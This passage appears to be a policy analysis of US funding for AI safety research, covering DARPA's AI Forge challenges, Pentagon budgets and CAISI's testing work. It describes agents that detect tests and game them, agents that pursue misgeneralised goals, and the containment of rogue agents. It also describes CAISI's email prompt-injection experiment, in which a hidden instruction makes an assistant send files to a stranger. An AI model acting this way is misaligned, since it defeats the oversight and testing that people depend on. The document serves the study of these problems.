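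For a commander, a model that its developer might restrict during an operation is unreliable, like a radio that the manufacturer can switch off. An alignment researcher might see the developer's control as a safeguard, because someone has to be able to correct a model that turns out to have hidden goals. Reliability may not have been the government's only motive for the designation. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

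### What DARPA's safety programmes paid for

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed the questions such a user would ask, including why the system did one thing rather than another, when it fails and how to correct an error. To correct an error, the user must first recognise it, which people often could not do with a superhuman system.

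DARPA judged explanations by their effect on the people who received them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes evaluations of users' understanding, trust and task performance. In the framework in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good explanation should improve the user's mental model, or knowledge of the system. The user and the system should then perform better together, and the user should come to trust the system to the right degree. Evaluators also measured the AI's own performance, in case the explainable version was less capable. For instance, an explainable drone might take longer because it has to interact with its user, but succeed more often.

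One XAI team tested its explanations, called CAMEL, in a small game built inside the strategy video game StarCraft II. The researchers measured participants' performance and mental models when they did the whole task alone, when they worked with an AI helper before any explanation, and when they worked with it after explanations. The task was hard enough for the helper to be useful, but the helper also had weaknesses, so participants had to work out when to rely on it.

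*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that the explanations improved both the participants' mental models of the helper and their performance with it. The team found no significant improvement in either without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone produced the gains. Some participants had "impressively wrong mental models" of the helper. After the explanations, they could better predict when it would do well or badly, and they used that knowledge in the game.

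This is good evidence that explanations can help an operator, at least in a game where researchers can compare participants' beliefs about the helper with its actual behaviour. Nobody could fully make that comparison for a planner whose work humans can't judge. The team also stressed that XAI provided explanations for users, not developers, whereas the search for hidden goals falls mostly to developers and auditors.

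Explanations may help less outside the laboratory. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of decision-support systems, found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to its initial assumption. Pilots under fire have even less time to do so.

Two other early programmes dealt with failures that engineers could reproduce on a runway or in front of a camera. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, sought evidence that vehicles using machine learning would operate safely, and engineers were to keep updating that evidence while the vehicles were in use. One team worked on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and added a separate monitor that could slow or stop the aircraft if the network went wrong.

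DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. "Deception" here means an enemy fooling the AI, for example with patterns painted on truck roofs, not deceptive alignment. GARD's researchers built open-source tools for attacking models and testing defences, and in 2024 DARPA passed the results to the Pentagon's central AI office. A separate intelligence-agency programme, TrojAI, looked for triggers that an attacker had hidden in a model.

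DARPA continued the work on attacks with *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals dated 12 March 2025. SABER funds an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA told bidders that the red team would get details of uncrewed ground and air vehicles at the programme's launch and during exercise planning. BAE Systems won a contract dated 1 February 2026, according to an award notice in SAM Daily (2026). Unlike the general's question, SABER involves vehicles, exercises and an enemy who might attack soon. Under the three-way test, it addresses a failure that already occurs and could worsen as attackers get more capable tools.

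AI Quantified, which DARPA launched in 2024, is more ambitious. Its goal is to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, first on single problems and then on whole classes. A guarantee covering problems that people cannot solve would help with superhuman systems. But mathematicians can only guarantee behavior that someone has defined precisely, and pursuing a commander's goals is much harder to define than finding a truck.

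CLARA comes closest to the second researcher's question. It combines machine learning, which handles messy data but is hard to explain, with automated reasoning, which produces steps that people or software can check but scales poorly to large problems. One of its example applications is planning military courses of action, so the researcher might win a grant of up to $2 million by proposing a planner that shows its logic. That would help officers check whether a plan follows from its stated assumptions, but the planner might still have picked assumptions that suit another goal.

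### Safety grants beside the 2027 request

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, to fund AI and a network linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Nearly four-fifths of this, $46.0 billion, would buy AI infrastructure such as government-owned supercomputers. Another $6.8 billion would put AI tools into military systems and offices, and $2.3 billion would go to the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network. Research into new AI methods would get $2.2 billion, less than 4% of the total. The largest possible CLARA grant is less than a thousandth of that $2.2 billion.

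These headline figures do not separate safety research from other AI research, so they do not measure how safety money is divided between reliability and superhuman alignment. They are also the amounts the department requested. The $46.0 billion is "mandatory" money, which would come from a separate budget bill instead of the annual defence appropriations act. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities for which the department requested mandatory funds. When the Service reviewed the weapons request, Congress had passed neither the defence policy law nor the defence appropriations act for 2027.

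The Department of War's documents show what Congress enacted for 2026 and what the department requested for 2027 in several broader categories. The two rows on Army AI research and classified programmes come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the department's list of research and development lines.

| Category, in billions of dollars | Enacted, 2026 | Requested, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole military budget | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
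| Science and technology | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Basic research, within science and technology | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Army science and technology lines named after AI and machine learning | 0.07 | 0 |
| Classified research and development programmes | 37.2 | 58.7 |

The department wants 44% more money overall but about 11% less for basic research, where speculative alignment work would fit best. The Army requested no money for the three budget lines named after AI and machine learning, which cover basic research, applied research and advanced technology, though it may be moving the work elsewhere.

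The department gives two reasons for the fall in science and technology funding. Extra money in 2026 let it start some projects early, and it moved $1.5 billion out of "underperforming and non-defense-specific research". The second reason is unusually direct evidence for the argument from national interest, because an alignment method that worked for every country's AI systems would not be specific to defence. But the department cut all kinds of research for this reason, and the published totals do not show whether any of it concerned AI safety.

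Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about the military's whole portfolio. Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the $343.7 billion requested for research and development, or about 17%. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified. If the department spent a thousandth of its classified research money on superhuman alignment, the $59 million would fund 29 CLARA projects of the largest size. But outside researchers would learn little from such work, so it would produce much less of the shared benefit that makes joint products valuable to other countries.

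### Long-range bets

DARPA often funds long-term research. In the late 1960s it paid for ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. Today it funds small projects called "seedlings" to move ideas from "disbelief" to "mere doubt", and offers prizes of up to $10 million to attract unconventional inventors. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Innovation Solutions Opening Announcement* (2025) excludes research that promises only evolutionary improvements. For fiscal 2026 the agency requested $360.5 million for a new line of basic research into scientific phenomena that might eventually have defence uses, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*.

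DARPA could fund the general's question as a seedling, without waiting for a squadron or command to ask for the answer. Its record suggests that it is more willing to accept ideas that may fail than ideas with no military use. If so, the need for a military beneficiary explains its safety portfolio better than short budget horizons do. A researcher seeking DARPA money for superhuman alignment would then do better to describe how the work would help a future commander than to promise quick results.

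### The committee on advanced AI

Congress has also told the Pentagon to think about systems that do not exist yet. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy law, enacted in December 2025, required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee these main duties:

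- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including artificial general intelligence
- forecast the technologies that could lead to it
- assess what adversaries are doing and how to defend against their use of advanced AI
- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it

The law does not define artificial general intelligence, as Lawfare points out, but the term usually means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

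Under the three-way test, some of this work concerns failures that grow with capability, and a serious study of override would have to consider AI that officers cannot judge. So if Congress orders it to, a military institution can take up such questions before it has a user or a test range for them. But the committee plans and advises, and the section gives it no research grants to award. Basumallik and colleagues note that it also has no dedicated staff or budget, and fear that its busy members will delegate the work to less powerful people. The committee could still lead to funding, because its strategy must cover the money, staff and infrastructure that the department needs for AI.

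Supporters of the committee also appeal to national interest. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (March 2026) presented the committee's work as important to competition with China. Rivalry can therefore draw official attention to superhuman systems, although an official worried about China may ask how soon America can build them before asking how to oversee them. Banks requested a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met, though the law does not require the department to announce either.

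## What the AI Forge programme asks researchers to solve

The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI can only plan and advise, but AI Forge has money for research. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. The programme is the closest available test of the argument from national interest, because a defence agency leads it and has published the safety problems it wants universities to solve. If the argument is right, few of those problems should concern AI whose work people cannot judge.

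AI Forge grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". In the plan, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), gives China as an example of the adversaries whose attacks the systems should withstand. Research in any of the three areas could serve either near-term reliability or superhuman alignment, so the programme's focus depended largely on who would write the list of problems.

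In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on 15 challenges, which DARPA published on 1 June and plans to revisit every six months, according to its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). In NSF's version of the announcement, its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani promised advances "for the benefit of U.S. national security and, ultimately, all Americans". An official who considered only citizens' interests would justify the programme in much the same way.

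### Money and conditions

AI Forge will fund university projects that cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards annually, according to its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The cap excludes computing costs because the programme separately provides computing power and access to leading models. Five projects at the cap would cost $7.5 million, or about 0.3% of what the Pentagon requested for research into new AI methods in fiscal 2027.

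Only US universities and military academies may lead a project, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university with strong groups in both battlefield robustness and scalable oversight has to choose between them. Selected teams present to a governing council at a "Pitch Day", and the winners later demonstrate their results to the council.

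The winners should release their work under permissive open-source licences. Any alignment result would then be a joint product, since US forces and anyone abroad could use it. AI Forge would therefore share the results it pays for, although the agencies that helped choose the questions had their own needs in mind.

### The 15 challenges under the three-way test

DARPA's challenge report, *AI Forge*, lists five challenges each under interpretability, control and robustness. The table below sorts them instead by the failure they address. A challenge gets a "yes" for growth if DARPA's description suggests that the failure gets worse as AI systems, including an attacker's, become more capable or more independent.

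| Challenge | Occurs now | Grows with capability | Only where people cannot judge the output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | | |
| Find what inside a model caused a decision | Yes | No | No | Many current explanations show correlation, not cause |
| Trace failures that build up over many steps | Yes | Yes | No | Longer tasks leave more places for the cause to hide |
| Automate explanations | Yes | Yes | No | Experts cannot keep up by hand as models grow |
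| Trace how an agent chose its actions | Yes | Yes | No | More independent agents make more complicated plans |
| Judge AI science that surpasses experts | Starting | Yes | Yes | No expert can mark the work |
| **Control** | | | | |
| Make models follow intent and ask when unsure | Yes | Yes | No | A capable model does more damage with a wrong goal |
| Record where each part of a system came from | Yes | Yes | No | AI agents write more of the code and training data |
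| Contain agents that may be misaligned | Yes | Yes | No | A more capable agent can find more ways out |
| Correct agents while they work | Yes | Yes | No | A faster agent gets further before anyone reacts |
| Predict behaviour in use from tests | Yes | Yes | No | Capable agents can learn that they are in a test |
| **Robustness** | | | | |
| Withstand poisoned training data | Yes | No | No | A few planted files can corrupt even a large model |
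| Defend against attackers who adapt | Yes | Yes | No | An attacker's AI can probe thousands of times a second |
| Keep groups of agents working when some are subverted | Yes | No | No | The danger rises with the number of agents |
| Protect systems that keep learning in use | Yes | No | No | Attackers can feed bad data to any such system |
| Measure robustness credibly | Yes | No | No | Test scores often fail to reflect real attacks |

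Ten of the 15 challenges concern failures that grow as models become more capable. If superhuman alignment covers all such failures, it accounts for two-thirds of the programme's challenges. An eleventh challenge, finding the causes of a model's decision, would also count if those causes are harder to find in larger models.

If the term covers only failures where people cannot judge the output, the count falls to one. A definition in between, which also covers failures that stem from a model's own goals or its ability to recognise tests, brings the count to four. Two more challenges, tracing an agent's choices and correcting it while it works, would also help against an agent with the wrong goals, but DARPA wants those tools for every kind of deviation, including ordinary mistakes.

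Fourteen of the fifteen challenges address failures that already occur, and the other addresses a failure that is beginning to occur. We would expect this from agencies that have to show a present need if the argument from national interest is right. It also means a team could take on nearly any of the challenges without studying superhuman AI.

### Four challenges close to superhuman alignment

The one challenge that passes the strict test concerns AI systems that do scientific research. DARPA asks how people can verify these systems' results once the systems surpass human experts, which is especially hard when there is no known answer to check against. The methods it wants improved include scalable oversight, AI systems that judge other systems' work, and ways to test whether those judges are reliable. The goal is a package of evidence that exposes errors and lets other scientists decide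 whether to build on a result. Producing such a package for the reactor proof that no engineer can follow would be progress on superhuman alignment.

DARPA placed this challenge under interpretability, so anyone looking for alignment work under "control" would miss it. The challenge also aims to speed up scientific discovery, including in AI itself, by building AI systems that are better at research. A team could therefore spend part of its grant making AI more capable.

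Another challenge concerns models that learn the wrong goal, which DARPA says can happen in two ways. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, something the model learned works in training but fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use the second term more narrowly, for a model that stays competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a supply-planning agent trained on exercises in which fuel always runs short might learn to hoard fuel. In a real campaign, it would then stockpile fuel efficiently while tanks went without.

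DARPA wants a model that detects the limits of its competence and requests guidance when the stakes are high. This would help if the supply agent detected that the campaign differed from the exercises. It would help much less if the agent were certain of a wrong goal, such as hoarding. DARPA also wants evidence that a model follows its operator's intent, which is closer to what superhuman alignment requires. But a team could satisfy much of the challenge with a classifier that passes blurry images to a human analyst.

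In the containment challenge, DARPA assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's or it may behave unpredictably on long tasks. This is AI control in its narrower sense, and it shows that DARPA takes misalignment seriously as a technical problem. The two main uses DARPA gives are stopping an AI scientist that goes rogue from doing physical or digital harm, and stopping an agent from leaking information between levels of classification. Even a well-meaning agent can leak information, so a project on leaks alone might teach alignment researchers little, though it would fit the call.

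The fourth challenge is to design tests that predict how an agent will behave in use. DARPA notes that capable agents can learn they are in a test environment and game the results, and it wants testers to look for deception and for goals that drift over time. It also wants estimates of rare catastrophic failures, which average scores hide. If an agent failed disastrously in one mission out of 10,000, a thousand test missions would have about a 90% chance of showing no such failure. Testers would need about 30,000 missions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

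Even that calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real missions, which a deceptively aligned agent would not do. So a good solution to the part about recognising tests would help alignment researchers far more than a larger set of missions, although either could win a grant.

These four challenges count against the strongest version of the argument from national interest. When asked to name problems for national security, officials and companies included misaligned goals, deception and work beyond human judgement, without needing a separate humanitarian case for any of them. DARPA's launch announcement also stated an aim of laying the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", although the same sentence put reliable behaviour "today" first.

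### Operators, missions and certification

The wording of the other challenges fits the argument better. DARPA wants causal explanations mainly so that operators can predict and audit what a model does on critical missions. It wants robustness measurements credible enough for the officials who certify systems. DARPA says the programme's hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. If faster adoption is the measure of success, research showing that no current method could make some type of agent safe to deploy would look like a failure, even if it prevented a disaster.

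DARPA also wants safeguards that do not slow the mission. It asks for containment that keeps the agent effective and corrections that take effect without disrupting operations. Defences against adaptive attackers must also preserve performance. These requests are reasonable, because people under fire may switch off a safeguard that gets in their way.

But the requirement could change which safeguards the council funds. One team might block every known way for an agent to exceed its permissions but double the time each task takes, while another blocks 99% of them with no delay. The second design may well be better if the agent only makes random errors, but it could be nearly worthless against a capable agent that searches for gaps, because the agent needs to find only one. DARPA acknowledges that checking every action may take too long, and asks for the strongest possible evidence of security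 given such trade-offs. The council will have to decide how much delay to accept for how much protection, and its sponsors include the armed services that would experience the delay.

DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of letting systems keep learning in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make that learning secure. A researcher who suspects that some systems should stop learning once deployed, because their goals might change along with their skills, would have to argue against the premise of the call.

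National interest plausibly explains much of this wording. A philanthropy worried about advanced AI would have no reason to protect the tempo of a military operation, and would probably accept a slow safeguard if it worked. But the wording matters less if applicants adopt it without changing their research. A team that wants to study deception can call its subjects "mission agents", run the same experiments, and publish methods that any company could use.

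### What a one-year project leaves out

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), contrasts AI Forge's fast pace with rigid government procurement that takes years. Most one-year projects would suit a well-defined engineering problem. For superhuman alignment, the effect of that pace depends on how long the research questions take to answer.

An AI scientist might recommend a coating and predict that it will protect a ship's hull for 20 years. A team has 12 months to show that its method for judging such claims works. It could test the method on old questions whose answers it hides from the judges, or on claims that a quick experiment can settle. Either test would show how well the method works for fast or familiar science, but good judging matters most for claims that take years to test.

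Other alignment questions can also fit into a one-year project. Researchers can test whether an oversight method keeps working as models improve by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and comparing several stronger models at once. According to Marge's slides, developers now release new models more often than once a year, so a new generation could arrive before a project ends. A year is enough for a first result, but hardly enough to guarantee anything about systems that do not exist yet.

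Some research would struggle to get into the AI Forge programme at all. Theories of hidden goals fit it no better than they fit DARPA's usual staged payments. A study of whether an agent's goals drift over several years of use cannot finish in one year, and an attempt to replace current training methods with safer ones might go through years of failed designs before producing one that could compete with a commercial model.

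According to GovSignals' guidance, universities can submit revised ideas in later rounds, which open about every six months. A long project could proceed as a series of short ones, but each has to match the challenges DARPA is publishing at the time. About 130 universities have joined, but DARPA expects to make several awards a year, so no team can count on a second grant. This is a considerable risk for a doctoral student who needs five years of funding.

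Marge explains the pace by saying that government must keep up with AI development, so rivalry may have contributed. But a funder with no national mandate could set the same deadline, and the deadline would hold back slow reliability research too.

### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that private industry does not focus on its challenges because they lack immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them short of money and attention. Marge puts it more bluntly in the slides, "The market will not solve this organically". If that is right, AI Forge is funding what a sensible public funder should, including one that free-rides by leaving to companies whatever they would do anyway.

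The premise is convincing for some of the challenges. Few commercial customers need an agent that moves between levels of classified information, or a system that keeps adapting while an enemy army tries to corrupt its data. A company could still sell such products to the Pentagon, but that market is small compared with the one for office software.

It is much less convincing for the four challenges closest to superhuman alignment. A company that sells AI scientists needs to show its customers that the results are right. One that sells coding agents will lose business if those agents delete files or leak passwords, so it has reason to pay for containment. Developers also want tests that predict how their products will behave. Commercial researchers have worked on such questions for years. Irving, Christiano and Amodei all worked at OpenAI when they proposed debate in 2018.

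DARPA's offer to companies also suggests that the benefits are not far away. On the programme page, DARPA promises them national security credibility and a chance to help shape how people will verify the next generation of AI systems. Eight companies helped agree on the challenges. DARPA says in the challenge report that it wants to reduce the risks of this research so that companies will invest in it, but the report gives no figures for what they already invest.

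A better case for public money is that much of the harm from a misaligned agent would fall on third parties, so its maker may spend too little on preventing it. The maker may also keep its best methods secret, while AI Forge's open licences would let others use the methods it funds. These are reasons to fund alignment research even where companies already do some of it, but DARPA's premise favours work they don't do at all. If the governing council takes that premise literally, it could reject a good proposal on AI deception because a company already has a team working on the problem.

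### The second list, and the first awards

By autumn 2026 a second list had replaced the first. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives nine questions in four groups, with "AI assurance" added to the original three:

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
| Control | Keep agents within authorised bounds; verify that people can still steer them as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous research and experimentation |
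| Robustness | Protect missions from adaptive adversaries; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs of AI that exceeds human expertise; maintain the case for trusting a system on a mission over time |

DARPA kept the question about science beyond human expertise, and its title now states the problem explicitly. The question moved from interpretability to assurance, which also includes a question about trusting a system on a particular mission. On the strict definition, it is still the only clear case of superhuman alignment, but it is now one of nine questions rather than one of 15. Most of that increase in share comes from merging other topics, so it is weak evidence that DARPA's priorities have changed.

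A more interesting change is that control of autonomous research now has a question of its own. On the first list, a rogue AI scientist was only one example under containment. The stakes could be very high if the research is the development of AI itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a 2025 workshop about that possibility. Some observers think fully automated AI research is on the way and could leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The heading would equally cover an automated chemistry laboratory, where a supervisor can inspect each experiment. Under the three-way test, a failure of control grows with capability, but it meets the strict definition only if people can no longer evaluate the AI's work.

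None of these questions has been funded yet. The first round closed on 24 August, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. In late November the programme's website still named no winners, and GovSignals had pointed applicants to a new schedule due on 23 October. Three months is not long for pitches, selection and contract negotiations, so the lack of announced awards does not suggest the programme is in trouble.

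The division of money between reliability and superhuman alignment is unknown, and the division of questions is a poor guide to it. Suppose the council makes six awards from the first list without regard to topic, so that each award is equally likely to go to any of the 15 challenges. There would be about a 66% chance that the challenge on judging superhuman science gets no award, and about a 16% chance that none of the four challenges closest to superhuman alignment gets one. Both chances would be higher if the council prefers projects that an air force or a cyber command could use within a year.

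## How commercial aims favour testing and standards

A government that wants its companies to sell more AI at home and abroad has to deal with customers who cannot tell good products from bad ones. Unlike soldiers, whom an army can order to use an AI system, customers such as hospitals can refuse to buy one.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads chest X-rays. Half the products on the market would save it $100,000 a year, and the other half are worthless. The hospital can't tell them apart, so it will pay at most their average value, $50,000 a year. If a good product costs $60,000 a year to supply, its maker would lose money at that price and leaves the market. The hospital realises that only worthless products remain and buys nothing. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example.

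A test that separates good products from bad ones lets the sale go ahead at any price between $60,000 and $100,000, so each sale creates $40,000 of value a year. Across 1,000 hospitals, the total is $40 million a year. But no single maker has much reason to pay for the test. Hospitals may distrust a test that a maker designed, and if they do trust it, the maker's competitors can use it too. If a government spends $5 million a year on the test, its hospitals and software companies gain eight times that amount.

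Selling AI to foreign hospitals is easier if they use the same test as hospitals at home. One aim of NIST's information technology laboratory is to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena", according to slides NIST presented in March 2026. The slides also describe planned roundtables with the White House science office on what stops hospitals, banks and schools from adopting AI. NIST meant to use the results to draw up a list of evaluation projects for CAISI, its AI testing centre (now CAISSI), that would lower those barriers. Such projects would address buyers' immediate concerns, such as how often the software misses a tumour, because a hospital deciding whether to adopt it has no reason to ask whether a far more capable system would deceive its doctors.

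### What a buyer's test leaves out

A certificate is of little use unless a second laboratory can get the same result. Two laboratories can, for example, run the same X-ray software on the same 10,000 old images and compare its answers with later biopsy results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance for this kind of test on language models and AI agents, intended to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. An automated benchmark needs a way to mark answers, so it is hard to build one for work beyond human judgement, which has no answer key, or for hidden goals, which have no agreed scoring method.

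Buyers also care more about averages than alignment researchers do. A hospital can judge the software by its overall error rate, but that rate can mask the rare disasters that a hidden goal might cause. NIST lists how to distinguish worst-case performance from average-case reliability among its open research questions, and warns that evaluators sometimes apply results beyond the test setting without justification.

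Committees also have to approve standards. In a pilot scheme, NIST writes "zero drafts", collects comments and plans to submit the results to the private bodies that issue standards. The first two outlines cover testing and the documentation of datasets and models. If a committee has 20 members and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting a requirement, the chance that all of them accept it is about 36%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to about 1%. Committees can often proceed without unanimity, but a requirement based on a disputed theory of how AI systems acquire goals would still be much less likely to pass than a requirement to publish error rates.

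Finally, a certificate has to apply to a product that is for sale, so research on systems that do not exist yet does not enable any purchases this year, though it may be valuable later.

Governments do not know how well standards achieve even their commercial aims. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* says a report for NIST found that AI standards often lack clear metrics. That report, Lane's (2026) *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, proposes a "theory of change", which sets out the steps from an activity to its intended results so that evaluators can check each one. The intended results include innovation, competition, less harm and public trust. Since standards have no long record of measured success, governments may prefer them because officials can point to a finished document and to companies that asked for it.

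### CAISI's mandate and money

CAISI's mandate combines trade with security. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluates American and foreign models, and helps industry develop standards. It is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. According to NIST, its national security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list isn't exhaustive, but an official would struggle to argue that the hidden goals of a future system are a demonstrable risk.

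The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. A Chinese model that secretly inserts flaws into its users' software would qualify. But if CAISI learned to detect such a model, American developers could use the method on their own models, so this part of the mandate could produce a joint product.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's actual resources at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Comparisons with Britain differ depending on which figure is used. ABC News reported that CAISI had about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget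 of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Proposals for CAISI's future budget vary widely.

| Proposal | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| House bill to put the centre into law, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for carrying out all its tasks | 84 |
| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | 100 |

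The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise the $20 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient, but withdrew the $100 million amendment and said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer also cites a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

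The president's request would add $16 million to a base of $11 million. (The slides in Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) round the total up to $28 million.) NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* justifies the increase by faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. It divides the new money into two parts:

- $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security
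- $5 million for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values"

The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. About $0.8 million of it, or 5%, would go to grants and another $3.0 million to research contracts, so CAISI would pay for little university research of any kind. Its own scientists could still work on superhuman alignment, and the centre has expertise. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate.

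NIST would measure the result by counting published reports on frontier models. It promises eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. A team that spent three years learning to detect hidden goals might add a single report, while a team that ran existing tests on each new model could add several a year. A philanthropy that counted reports would create the same incentive to run existing tests.

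NIST's budget request also cuts funding for exploratory measurement research, which might have included speculative ways of measuring AI, from $25.8 million to $20.0 million. The request cuts most of NIST's other laboratory work too, so this cut is not evidence of hostility to alignment.

More money might not change CAISI's priorities much. IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions give the centre. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, monitoring AI and running evaluations $13.7 million, and sharing findings and working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million. Bringing AI expertise into government would cost $3.5 million, which would cover recruitment, hackathons and a small team to work with DARPA on interpretability, AI control and robustness. Even if all $3.5 million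 went to research, it would be about 7% of the $52 million for the four items, before computing and support costs. The smaller, $26 million version of the centre could not afford the DARPA collaboration.

### Product reliability

CAISI's work falls into three groups: product reliability, misuse and foreign-model security, and loss of control. The reliability work serves customers most directly. CAISI tests general abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and NIST has published documents on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release.

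In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Exclusive data are valuable because a developer may train a model on public test questions, even by accident. The model can then remember the answers, and a buyer who relies on its score will overestimate how well it handles new work.

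Better measurement of this kind would help alignment researchers compare methods on tasks that people can grade. It would help less on tasks the examiners don't understand, because they need to know the answers to grade a test, even when its questions are kept secret.

### Misuse and foreign models

Much of CAISI's security work is about what an attacker could do with or to an AI model. The centre leads a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, war and homeland security. The taskforce assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

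CAISI also studies "agent hijacking". For example, an assistant reading its user's email might obey an instruction, hidden in a message, to send private files to a stranger. To test this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that searches for attacks by repeatedly keeping the ones that work best and varying them. The amount of searching needed to break a model measures its security. CAISI found that ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt.

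CAISI also reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. For a foreign bank choosing between the two, that result is both a security warning and a reason to buy American. Commercial and security motives both support running this experiment, so it is hard to say how much of the work either one explains.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, focusing on agents. It covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Researchers need this shared vocabulary to compare defences, but the taxonomy takes a human attacker as its starting point.

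The same month, CAISI's draft guidance on uplift came out as NIST SP 2400-801, with comments open until 22 February 2027. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI model, let the rest use ordinary resources, and compare how well the groups do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that such studies increasingly inform decisions about whether and how to deploy frontier models. They measure how much a model helps people in practice, which researchers can't learn by searching its answers for dangerous text, because a frightening answer may be of no practical use to a novice and many harmless-looking answers may together help a lot.

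Uplift is expensive to measure precisely. Suppose 100 people attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous task with AI help and another 100 attempt it without, and 30 succeed in the first group and 20 in the second. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the AI may have made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14. A government that wants reliable estimates for every important model could easily spend CAISI's entire present budget on such trials.

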